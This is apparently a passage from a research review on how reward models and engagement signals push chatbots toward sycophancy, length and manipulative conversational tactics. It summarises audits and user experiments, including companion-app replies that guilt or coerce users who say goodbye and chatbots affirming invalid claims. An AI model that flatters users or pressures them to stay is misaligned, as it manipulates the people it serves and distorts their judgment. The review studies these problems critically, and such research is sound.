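Here $z$ is the difference in the feature between the two responses, $\ell$ is their difference in length, and $\sigma$ converts log-odds into a probability. The weight $w_1$ estimates how much the feature matters when the responses are equally long.

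A program can count words, but detecting flattery takes judgment, so auditors now usually use a language model for it. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) has a model rate from 0 to 10 how much a response "agrees with or flatters the user". A response that agrees with the user could get a high rating even if the user is right.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in all five chatbots they tested. They also found that people tended to choose responses that matched the user's views, which suggested that human feedback teaches chatbots to be sycophantic.

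In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation on three datasets. In Chatbot Arena, visitors to a website vote between two chatbots' answers. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic paid workers to pick the more helpful response. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four responses. A language model rated each response from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation) and judged whether the user's claim was valid. The model matched the human majority on 92% of the 299 examples checked.

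| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response agreed more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both agreed equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Chosen response agreed less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Difference between more and less | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Same difference, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Same difference, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

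People slightly favoured agreement, often when the user was right. Chatbot Arena is the worrying exception, since its voters favoured agreement most strongly when a user's moral claim was invalid. Each subgroup has more than 100 comparisons. If the Arena subgroup has only slightly more than 100, its margin of error is about 13 points, so the preference is probably real but its size is uncertain. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when a dataset is full of valid claims, raters can have good reasons to prefer agreement, but a reward model trained on it can still learn that agreement is good in general.

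In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same 1-billion-parameter model 25 times on different parts of a dataset, so that each comparison was in the training data for 20 of these reward models and absent for the other five. They coded 84 features of every response and used a small neural network to predict from them how likely the reward models were to pick the response that people had chosen. They did this for Community Alignment and for PRISM, which contains responses from 21 chatbots. On unseen comparisons, the features accounted for 52% of the variation in this likelihood for PRISM and 38% for Community Alignment.

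The reward models generalized well to unseen comparisons in which people had chosen the longer, more complex response or the one that complied with a request. They had to memorize the cases in which people had chosen a shorter response or a refusal. The three measures of sycophancy made little difference. In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which chatbot had written the response, so the reward models seem to have learned to recognize the style of chatbots that people tended to like.

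The result on length fits earlier work. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2024) found that training on length alone could match much of the apparent gain from a full reward model. Verhoeven and colleagues add that a reward model may learn exceptions to the length rule in its training data and still apply the rule elsewhere.

Regression can only identify features that the auditor thought to code, and its estimates depend on which other variables are included, as Wang and colleagues found with clicks at Pinterest. Verhoeven and colleagues describe their results as associations.

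### One response with and without a compliment

Editing a response avoids much of this problem. Suppose Dana asks how much notice she must give, and the chatbot answers, "You have to give 30 days' notice in writing." An auditor makes two more versions of the answer, each with a different opening added, and scores all three with a reward model. The scores in this example are invented.

| Opening | Score |
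|---|---|
| None | 1.90 |
| "Here is what I can tell you about notice." | 2.05 |
| "Great question, and smart of you to check first." | 2.30 |

The version with the compliment scores 0.40 higher than the plain one, but it is also nine words longer. Nine neutral words add 0.15, so the compliment adds about 0.25. If the reward model learned from comparisons, a gap of 0.25 predicts that annotators would choose the compliment over the neutral opening 56% of the time. Under optimization with $\beta = 4$, the same gap would raise the share of responses with a compliment from 10% to 23%, if those responses otherwise scored like the rest.

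One edited response proves little, so an auditor needs many prompts and usually has a language model make the edits. The model may also make unintended changes, such as smoothing the wording or dropping a detail. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem by having a language model add the feature to a response, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions, which both contained side effects of rewriting.

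The method doesn't guarantee that an edit changes only the intended feature. In the printed example, the plain version states that research shows the health benefits of exercise. The flattering version tells the user that they are "absolutely right to ask" and calls the question insightful, but no longer mentions research. A lower score for the flattering version could reflect either change.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested length, lists, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, using 100 questions for each, and collected three human votes on every pair of responses. They scored the pairs with four public reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, and also asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge them. The four reward models were trained on the same collection of data, so their results are not independent.

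The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs overall, and on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. The models favoured versions with lists 89.5% of the time and longer versions 60.1% of the time. Human voters liked lists too, so the models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs. People chose flattering versions about half the time, and the reward models chose them slightly less often. The three chatbots acting as judges chose them about 75–85% of the time.

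Counting how often a reward model favours a feature can exaggerate its bias. If people choose the version with a list 55% of the time, a perfectly accurate reward model would score that version 0.20 higher (the log-odds of 55%) and so favour it in every pair. The count would be 100% even though the model had the preference exactly right. Converting average score gaps into predicted votes would give a fairer comparison. This exaggeration doesn't explain the results on jargon and vagueness, because a reward model that always favoured whichever kind of answer won more votes would disagree with the human majority on at most half of the pairs.

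Reward models can also match people on average but disagree with them on many individual pairs. On flattery, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on about 41% of pairs. People split about evenly, so a reward model that ignored their reasons would disagree on about 50%.

Some of that disagreement is noise in the votes. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair in a set on how engaging a response was. Against one annotator's vote, training barely improved the reward models' accuracy, which stayed at 59–60%. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, training raised accuracy from 67% to 71%. An audit that relies on single votes could miss a real difference between reward models.

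Some developers train chatbots on grades from language-model judges, so the gap between these judges and reward models matters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. They trained one 3-billion-parameter model on grades that emphasized these values and another on grades that suppressed them. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with the emphasized values. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions, so the result doesn't apply to every rubric.

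### Extracting features from preference data

An edit tests only the feature that the auditor already has in mind. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, found features automatically instead. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one embedding in each pair from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs this difference from a few active features. It had 32 features, of which about four were active for a typical pair.

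A language model read five pairs in which a feature was strong and described how the two responses differed. A second language model used the description to label new pairs, and the team kept the feature only if those labels matched its activity. A logistic regression then estimated how much the feature changed a response's chance of winning, with length held constant.

The method recovered about two thirds of the predictive signal in a full reward model. Annotators in one dataset wrote down their reasons, and 60% of these reasons matched an active feature, while 33% matched randomly chosen inactive features.

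The results differed sharply between the seven datasets:

- In HH-RLHF, giving direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question raised a response's win rate by 7 points. Expressing uncertainty or deflecting lowered it by 14.
- In Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 points, and headings, lists and bold text raised it by 19.
- On Reddit, where votes on comments serve as preferences, encouragement and personal anecdotes gained 10 points over practical guidance. Jokes also helped on Reddit but hurt in HH-RLHF.
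- In Community Alignment, optimistic answers that left out criticism gained 12 points, whereas Reddit users favoured a critical stance.

Warmth is therefore not consistently preferred across these datasets, so a reward model trained on a mixture of them would receive contradictory signals about it.

The extracted features can also be spurious. In Community Alignment, mentioning sustainability was associated with a 34-point lower win rate, although most of the annotators placed themselves at the political centre or left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that the prompts had little to do with sustainability. A reward model could learn to penalize the topic even when a user asks about it. The team notes that its estimates are correlations.

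These features describe the data, but a reward model may learn different ones from it. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) extracts features in a similar way from inside a reward model. GPT-4o describes the text that activates each feature, and the researchers sort the features by whether they align with or contradict human preferences. Among those that aligned, one responded to structured calculation and programming, and another to themes such as privacy and respect.

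### Why a reward model can pass an audit and still fail

An audit of existing responses can't show what a chatbot will write after optimization. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter chatbot against a public reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens (word pieces) in a response. The penalty shortened responses, but the chatbot also worded them more confidently and became less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Its score on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy didn't change either, so the penalty caused the shift.

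When a policy can no longer gain from one spurious feature, it may rely more on another, which Lamparth and colleagues call bias substitution. This can happen because length, confidence and flattery are partly correlated with quality and with each other. They prove that no measurement on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a successful fix from one that moved the bias elsewhere, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every response. Two reward models can agree on responses that are common in the audit set but differ on rare ones, which optimization may favour.

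They recommend optimizing against the repaired reward model, by best-of-N or by training, and then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the new responses. They surveyed 30 published repair methods and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out substitution. Their demonstration used one small chatbot and one reward model, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often.

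### What should carry over to engagement labels

Few audits exist of reward models trained on user behaviour. The closest published examples are by Pang and colleagues and by Nie and colleagues at Meta, and neither group audited a model trained on return visits.

In a small study, Nie and colleagues found that their thumbs-up and continuation models ranked versions of the chatbot much as their preference-trained reward model did. This gives some reason to expect findings from preference audits to carry over to engagement-trained models. But Meta's annotators chose the more engaging response, while HH-RLHF's chose the more helpful one. Reward models that rank whole chatbots similarly can also score a single feature differently.

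Meta's heart model also gave low scores to justified refusals, so this finding holds for at least one engagement label. A continuation label could reverse it, because a user who argues with the refusal sends another message. The preference for direct advice over clarifying questions probably holds for hearts too, but it should reverse under a continuation label, as with closing questions. Neither theory nor evidence gives a clear prediction for return visits.

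The preference for length is harder to predict. Annotators see answers side by side, where a long one may look more thorough than a short one, but a user normally sees only one answer. Meta's heart model barely favoured length. A continuation label could count against a thorough answer, as it did with Dana's printer. However, if people with long, complicated projects receive longer answers and also return more often, confounding could make a return-trained model favour length anyway.

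Chatbot Arena is probably the best guide to how engagement labels treat flattery, because its voters are ordinary users judging answers to their own prompts. They strongly prefer agreement with invalid moral claims, which fits Shapira and colleagues' suspicion that such raters produce more sycophantic reward models. Community Alignment's annotators also rated responses in their own conversations, yet they slightly disfavoured agreement with such claims. However, their four options all came from one model prompted for diverse values, and the options seldom differed in how much they agreed with the user. Overall, the evidence weakly suggests that engagement labels favour flattery more than paid annotators do.

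Confounding can also cause a model trained on engagement labels to reward features that would hardly appear in a preference audit, such as saying goodbye. Auditors should test for these features as well as for length and flattery.

An auditor should report each edit's effect relative to the usual spread of scores among drafts for the same prompt. When a reward model scores all drafts nearly alike, as happened with predicted return on Ash, a tiny bonus can decide the ranking.

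## Experiments on closing questions and emotional appeals

An audit can show that a reward model favours closing questions or emotional appeals, but measuring their effects on people requires an experiment on users. Most published experiments cover only the few minutes after a message appears. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp found that emotional appeals keep people chatting after they have said goodbye, but didn't measure whether those people came back another day.

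### What a decisive experiment needs

Suppose a developer wants to know whether closing questions bring people back. One model writes every response, and a program deletes any closing question from the responses shown to half of the users.

An experiment on retention has to randomly assign each user, rather than each message, to a version. If it randomized by message, nearly everyone would see a mixture of versions, and a return visit couldn't be credited to either one. Randomizing by message is better suited to immediate outcomes, such as whether the user replies, but earlier messages can still affect how people react to later ones. Because of this concern, *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)* (2018) discarded scores from returning users when testing chatbots on Amazon's Alexa voice assistant. That makes the scores easier to interpret, but a retention experiment can't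 exclude returning users because it measures whether people return.

Deleting one sentence from a response keeps the model and the rest of the response fixed, which comparing two models can't do. Meta's chatbot trained on heart reactions asked fewer closing questions but was also more cheerful, so its live test can't isolate the effect of the questions. Deletion can also remove something the user needs, such as a closing question about which state she lives in when she has asked about notice. The developer should therefore check a sample of edited responses for changes in accuracy, tone and length.

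The experiment also has to run long enough. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) presents a mathematical model in which recommendation quality and the rate at which users leave can give conflicting results during an A/B test, even though the two goals agree in the long run. This happens because a new algorithm is at first tested on the mix of users that the old one produced.

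The developer should record task success as well as return visits, for example by asking a random sample of users whether they got what they came for. Otherwise, a rise in return visits could mean either that the questions helped users or that more users left with their problems unsolved. The analysis should include everyone in each group, even people who left after one message.

### How many users it takes

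For a test at 5% significance with 80% power, the number of users needed in each group is approximately

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p\,(1-p)}{d^2}$$

where $p$ is the baseline retention rate and $d$ is the change to detect. The 16 comes from requiring the true difference to be 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for significance plus 0.84 for power). The squared standard error of a difference between two groups is $2p(1-p)/n$, and $2 \times 2.8^2$ is 15.7. With baseline retention of 20%, $16\,p\,(1-p)$ is 2.56.

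| Change in retention | Users per group |
|---|---|
| 2 points (20% to 22%) | 6,400 |
| 1 point | 25,600 |
| Half a point | 102,400 |
| 0.2 points | 640,000 |

The required sample size rises further if few users encounter the feature. Suppose an edit affects only how the chatbot answers a goodbye, and one user in eight says goodbye. A 2-point effect on those users is a quarter-point effect on all users, which takes about 410,000 users per group to detect. If the developer instead assigns users to versions when they first say goodbye and analyses only them, 6,400 per group is enough. Finding that many takes about 51,200 chatbot users per group.

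Academic trials are far smaller than this. The trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* had about 109 people per group, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 15 points or more between two groups. It also required daily use, so participants didn't choose whether to come back. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) measured later use, four weeks after the trial ended. Of the 65 people in each group who answered, 22% of the chatbot group had kept using the chatbot, and 62% of the control group had kept playing their word games. A 40-point difference is easy to detect with groups of 65, but this one is between a chatbot and a different activity, and the effect of one trait would almost certainly be much smaller.

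Companies have enough users to run large experiments on whether people return. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a two-month experiment at Pinterest, with about 12 million users in each group, that found increases of 0.95% to 1.42% in clicks on pins that people had saved and returned to. Nie and colleagues typically gave each version of Meta's character chatbot about 10% of traffic for a week, though they were comparing whole models rather than individual response features. Researchers outside such companies usually have to rely on what people do within a session or say they would do later.

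### How companion apps answer a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues studied companion apps, which offer friendship, romance or emotional support. They first checked how often people say goodbye to chatbots by searching conversations for 60 phrases such as "gtg" and "talk to you later". These phrases appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellbeing app. The figure was 11.8% in one of their earlier studies, in which people chatted with a companion every day for a week.

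Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations, appearing in over 50% of the longest ones. The team takes this as a sign that engaged users are more likely to say goodbye. That may be true, but the search covered whole conversations, so longer ones had more chances to contain a matching phrase.

The researchers then audited six popular apps, running 200 conversations on each. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, the team sent a stock goodbye, and two of the researchers classified the app's reply. Replies used at least one manipulative tactic in 59% of cases on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish never used one. The average is 37.4% over the five apps that did (374 of 1,000 replies) and 31% over all six. Tangermann's press account, *Harvard Research Uncovers the Emotional Tactics Behind AI Chatbots*, gives 43%, but the counts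 in the 2025 working paper support 37.4%.

| Tactic | What the chatbot does | Share of the 374 manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving will hurt it | 21.1% |
| Pressure to respond | Presses the user with questions | 19.8% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at a benefit or a piece of news for staying | 15.5% |
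| Coercive restraint | Writes as if the user can't leave without permission | 13.4% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user hadn't said it | 3.2% |

The shares add up to 107%, so some replies used more than one tactic.

The audit is good evidence that these replies are common after short conversations, but it doesn't show what causes them. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the team picked popular characters from the screen, and a character whose creator made it jealous will object to a goodbye however the reward model scores that reply. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether optimization, developers' instructions or fine-tuning is responsible. Chai, the company known to have trained reward models on continued conversation, had the lowest rate of the five. This suggests that other causes matter a great deal, but it doesn't rule out engagement labels, since Chai's method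 may have changed since 2023.

### What happens after the chatbot objects

In the main experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion chatbot the team had built on GPT-4. Each participant then chose one of three stock goodbyes. Jessie replied with a fixed message that depended on the participant's randomly assigned group, and the participant could leave or chat for up to ten more minutes. This design isolates the effect of the message much better than comparing two models would, because every group had used the same chatbot until then.

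In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a single goodbye and one of these replies, and imagined that the reply came from a fictional company's app. They rated how likely they were to stop using the app on a 100-point scale. The table combines the two experiments.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
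| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one, by margins far too large to be chance. The paper's headline figure, that such replies raise engagement after a goodbye by up to 14 times, is accurate for the number of messages. The ratio is so large because hardly anyone replies to a neutral goodbye. The most effective reply drew about 3.4 extra messages, averaging around five words each, and kept people 82 seconds longer.

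The experiment can't separate the effect of emotional pressure from the effect of leaving the exchange open. The neutral reply wished the person a calm and peaceful day, which leaves nothing to answer, while each of the others gave the person something to respond to. No group received a friendly question such as "Same time tomorrow?", which might also have drawn a reply. The experiment does show that emotional pressure and an open exchange together draw replies, which is enough for a reward model trained on replies to learn to favor the combination.

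Another experiment with 1,160 people compared the "one more thing" reply with a neutral one after either 5 or 15 minutes of chat. The "one more thing" reply again kept people chatting longer, and the length of the earlier chat made no detectable difference. The result may not extend to people who have talked to the same companion for months.

### Curiosity, anger and good manners

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether curiosity, guilt, anger or enjoyment explained why people stayed. After the conversation, participants rated how they had felt on reading Jessie's reply, and the team estimated how much of the effect on behaviour each feeling explained. Curiosity helped to explain the effect of "one more thing" on messages, words and time. Anger helped to explain the extra messages and words for all five replies, but not the extra time, which fits people sending short, irritated messages.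 Guilt and enjoyment did not explain any of the effects.

This kind of analysis is weaker than the experiment around it because the team randomized the replies but not the feelings. People also rated their feelings after the extra chat, which may have affected the ratings. The comparison of average ratings in the 5- and 15-minute experiment is stronger evidence. The "one more thing" reply raised average curiosity to 68 out of 100, compared with 50 to 52 for the neutral reply, but expected enjoyment was about the same in both groups (57 or 58, compared with 56 to 58).

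Curiosity as measured explains little of the behaviour, though. The team estimates that it accounts for 0.25 to 0.30 extra messages, which is less than a tenth of the total effect if that effect was about as large as in the main experiment.

The messages suggest another reason. The team read 250 conversations in which the person had written back after a manipulative reply. In 42.8% the person was polite, in 30.5% curious and in 14.8% annoyed or uncomfortable. In 75.4% the person said again that they wanted to leave. One participant told Jessie, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Because the participant replied, Jessie's plea would get a 1 under Chai's continuation label.

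### The cost, and who pays it

Clingy and coercive replies irritated people. A third of those who wrote back after Jessie grabbed their arm reacted negatively, as did a fifth of those who wrote back after it said it existed solely for them. In the experiment with the fictional app, these two replies raised people's intention to stop using it by 28 and 24 points, and made them more inclined to warn others about it and to think its maker deserved to be sued.

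People rated the "one more thing" reply as more manipulative than the neutral reply, but their intention to quit was slightly lower, and the data are hard to reconcile with an increase of more than about 3.5 points. The neutral reply was a curt "Okay. That's all for now", which may itself have put people off and hidden a small increase. Even so, the tactic that kept people in the conversation longest seems to be the one they object to least, so a developer who tracked only complaints and session length would have no reason to remove it.

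### Why staying longer doesn't imply coming back

None of these experiments recorded a return visit. Participants were paid to take part, Jessie was available only within the study, and when participants said whether they intended to quit, they were answering about an app that doesn't exist.

A small drop in the chance that people return could cancel the extra time. Suppose people chat for 15 minutes per session and have an 80% chance of coming back after each one, which gives an average of five sessions. A reply that adds 82 seconds makes each session 9% longer. If it also lowers the chance of returning to 78.2%, the average falls to about 4.6 sessions and total time is unchanged. Detecting that 1.8-point drop would take about 7,700 people per group. The main experiment had about 190 per group, so even if the team had been able to track returns, it could have detected only a change of about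 11 points or more.

Other evidence also suggests that conversation length and retention can respond differently. Chai's continuation model lengthened conversations the most and improved retention the least. De Freitas and colleagues note that many companion apps have sessions as long as those of video games but lose most of their users over time. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) used differences in how slowly the first answer arrived to analyse about 320,000 conversations on compar:IA, a site where visitors compare chatbots. When the first answer took 2.7 times as long, the share of visitors who asked a second question fell by about 2 percentage points, from an average of 23%. The estimated fall in the share who returned within seven days was 0.1 or 0.6 points, depending on the method, and neither estimate is clearly different from zero. Although delay is not a feature of a response's wording, this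 pattern is a reason not to infer one outcome from the other.

### Closing questions and teaser endings in assistants

There is very little randomized evidence on closing questions in current assistants. The closest tests come from the Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition in which university teams built chatbots for Alexa devices.

In *Let's Get Personal*, Bowden and Walker (2023) tested playful questions during a conversation, such as whether the user would rather own a lion or a gorilla. For five days, 75% of traffic went to a version that could ask these questions and 25% to a version that couldn't. They counted only conversations of more than six exchanges.

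| Conversations | Number | Average length in exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Version without the questions | 232 | 22.1 |
| Version with the questions, all conversations | 763 | 22.5 |
| At least one question asked | 313 | 37.4 |
| At least two | 111 | 58.3 |
| At least three | 51 | 71.8 |

Bowden and Walker conclude that the questions make conversations longer and better, because the differences become significant once they require a conversation to contain at least one or two questions. But only the first two rows compare randomly assigned groups, and their results are practically equal. The chatbot could ask one such question per topic, so a conversation had to last through three topics to contain three. By the figures above, the 450 conversations in which the chatbot asked none averaged about 12 exchanges. The long conversations contained the questions because they were long, just as the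 long chats in Moore and colleagues' logs had more time to turn romantic.

Ratings followed the same pattern. The two versions scored 3.71 and 3.78 out of 5 on how interested users would be in talking to the chatbot again. A second test used open-ended hypothetical questions and covered 2,661 conversations. It also found no difference in rating or length by assigned version, though it could not rule out an increase in length of up to about 12%.

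*Alquist 2.0* (2020) describes a similar result. The team added five questions to the chatbot's opening, on topics such as family, holidays and work, because they expected a longer introduction to produce longer conversations. The results were nearly identical for the 906 rated conversations with the short opening and the 883 with the long one.

Offering people a fun fact is closer to a teaser, because they have to say yes to hear it. In *The Wizard of Curiosities* (2023), Alexa users who accepted an offer rated the conversation 3.94 out of 5, those who didn't accept rated it 3.55, and users of a version without offers rated it 3.62. People who accept are probably enjoying themselves already, so the fair comparison is between everyone who could get an offer and everyone who couldn't. The first group averaged about 3.83, or about 0.2 higher. *Leveraging Interesting Facts to Enhance User Engagement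 with Conversational Interfaces* (2024) reports much larger gains from showing facts in a voice assistant, 40% in satisfaction and 37% in conversation length, but it compared only 150 conversations with facts to 300 without. Neither paper reports whether people came back.

Questions can also reduce engagement. *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes an experiment with 180 people on clarifying questions that a chatbot asks before it answers. People who got these questions engaged less with the answer, measured by time spent on it and sources opened, and were more willing to use it unchanged, even when it contained errors. Lower engagement is a bad sign here, but a reward model trained on replies would not detect the problem.

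Observational studies of assistants have mixed findings on whether questions increase engagement. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) matched similar conversations and found that users engaged more after a chatbot asked a curious question, though the paper warns that the user's prior interest could explain both the question and the engagement. In *Data Discovery using LLMs* (2025), where people used chatbots to look for datasets, 77 responses contained a yes/no question, usually an offer of further help, and participants seemed to ignore most of them. If that is typical, the link between closing questions and engagement in ordinary logs comes more from which users receive the questions than from the questions' effect on them.

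The best randomized evidence on teaser endings comes from Jessie's "one more thing", which hints at withheld information as a teaser does. An online post, *engagement bait is probably a system prompt phenomenon*, tests when recent assistants write teasers, but not how users respond to them. Jessie's result may not transfer to an assistant. The effect could be weaker because someone who has just asked how to rake a yard hasn't said goodbye, so there is no departure to delay, or stronger because the promised tip might be worth having.

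## Experiments on flattery, agreement and warmth

Experiments on flattery and agreement have been larger and cleaner than those on closing questions. Typically, a team tells one copy of a language model to support whatever the user thinks, gives another copy different instructions, and randomly assigns people to the two versions. Four teams reported such experiments in 2026. Their results seem to conflict, largely because the teams compared the flattering chatbot with different alternatives.

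### Four experiments and their comparisons

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked 800 people in the US to recall a real quarrel and discuss it with a chatbot for eight turns. One version endorsed the person's actions about as often as leading commercial chatbots would, and the other disapproved. Another 1,605 people imagined that they were the poster of a dilemma on Reddit, where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and read a single reply to it.

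*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of GPT-4o. The sycophantic version affirmed the user's views, the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one questioned the user's reasoning. In one experiment, 500 people briefly discussed a personal problem with all three, unlabelled and in random order, then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. In another, the researchers assigned 1,364 people to one of the versions or to no chatbot, and those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks.

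In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. Each person talked to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The default version had no special instructions about style, the objective version put accuracy ahead of agreement, and the other two were mildly and strongly sycophantic.

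Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked 1,510 people to make ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Before about two thirds of the decisions, people chatted for a few minutes with either an ordinary friendly chatbot or a more sycophantic one, which tried to make them confident in the option they already leaned towards.

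The table sorts the results by what each team measured. Positive numbers favour the more agreeable chatbot.

| Outcome | Experiment | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated quality | Cheng and colleagues, live chat | Endorsing or disapproving | +0.46 on a 7-point scale |
| Rated satisfaction | Naveed and Fain | Default or objective | +0.64 on a 5-point scale |
| Rated satisfaction | Naveed and Fain | Sycophantic or default | No clear difference |
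| Rated usefulness | Conlon and Schwardmann | More sycophantic or ordinary | −0.07 on a 5-point scale |
| Stated likelihood of returning | Cheng and colleagues, live chat | Endorsing or disapproving | +0.61 on a 7-point scale |
| Forced choice | Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic, neutral or challenging | 54.6% chose sycophantic |
| Choosing the same chatbot for a later task | Conlon and Schwardmann | More sycophantic or ordinary | −1.5 points, with an average of 65% |
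| Messages exchanged | Naveed and Fain | All four versions | No clear difference |
| Finishing a three-week study | Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic, neutral or challenging | No clear difference |

### Endorsement compared with disapproval or neutrality

In the live chats that Cheng and colleagues ran, people who talked to an endorsing chatbot rated their likelihood of returning higher than people who talked to a disapproving one, with a 95% interval of 0.33 to 0.88 points for the difference. The width of that interval implies that answers typically differed between people by about 2 points. If the answers followed a bell curve, a person from the endorsing group would have about a 59% chance of giving a higher answer than a person from the disapproving group, so the effect is clear but the groups overlap a great deal. The effect was larger, at 0.83 and 0.96 points, when people read a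 reply to a Reddit dilemma than when they discussed a quarrel of their own.

Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement only with disapproval, so their participants might have disliked criticism rather than liked flattery. They left out a neutral version because participants often took neutral replies as implicit approval. Ibrahim and colleagues included a neutral version and used a second language model call to remove validating language from its responses. People still preferred the sycophantic version. The published test statistic implies that about 25% and 20% of people chose the other two versions, so the sycophantic version was more than twice as popular as either, but the statistic does not show which of the two got which share.

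People who chose the sycophantic version were more likely to explain their choice by saying that it had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging version were more likely to say that its advice was objective. In a separate experiment with 391 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that the sycophantic version scored higher than the neutral one on emotional support and on recognizing the user's strengths, but found no clear difference in practical advice.

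About 45% of people didn't choose the sycophantic version, even though each conversation lasted only three turns. Training one reward model on everyone's choices would push the chatbot towards the majority's taste and make it worse for many of the others.

The PsyPost news article *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes an experiment that separated two components of sycophancy, validation and a one-sided choice of facts. Validation was the main reason people enjoyed the conversation, while the one-sided facts were the main reason their attitudes became more extreme and more certain. If that holds generally, a chatbot that validates people's feelings could give them both sides of the facts without making the conversation much less enjoyable. Training a reward model on enjoyment would not teach it to penalize one-sided facts, though.

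### More flattery than a chatbot already gives

Default chatbots are already very agreeable. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 leading models 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models affirmed the author's behaviour in 51% of cases. Naveed and Fain found that their default chatbot agreed with users' stated views 72–80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral.

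People rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and as less trustworthy than the default. Neither sycophantic version scored clearly higher than the default, but with about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed a small gain from extra flattery. The strongly sycophantic version was much less reliable. In a test where the user kept pressing for a wrong answer, it ended up with the right one 8.7% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the default and 81.9% for the objective version. Naveed and Fain note that their instructions changed the chatbot's tone along with how much it agreed, so people may have disliked how the objective version expressed disagreement rather than the disagreement itself.

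Conlon and Schwardmann had a much larger sample of about 10,000 conversations. Their more sycophantic instructions raised the share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the user's leaning from 62% to 77%. People found this chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 points less likely to want the same chatbot again. The team acted on that choice for a random 1% of participants, so people had a reason to answer honestly. The drop has a standard error of 0.8 points, so the true effect could be zero, but a gain of even half a point is unlikely. By comparison, replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 made people 5.6 points more likely to choose the same chatbot again. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that developers may already have set flattery close to the level users like best.

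The kind of task may matter too. Many decisions in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiments had a correct answer or a cash reward, and people wanted a chatbot's help more often when there was a correct answer. People describing a quarrel may mainly want to feel understood, while encouragement is of little use for working out a tax bill. This explanation is a guess, because the four experiments also differ in models, instructions and pay. Conlon and Schwardmann didn't test a chatbot that flattered less than the ordinary one, which people might have liked even better.

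The experiments suggest that approval rises as a chatbot goes from critical to moderately agreeable, and then levels off. This could still lead a reward model to favour excessive flattery. Suppose users give a thumbs up to 2% of critical responses, 3% of politely agreeable ones and 3% of gushing ones, but the logs contain almost no gushing responses. A reward model might learn that approval rises with agreement and predict 4% for gushing responses, and optimization would then make them common. Gao and colleagues blamed this kind of error for most of the decline in their gold scores.

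### Flattery that people notice

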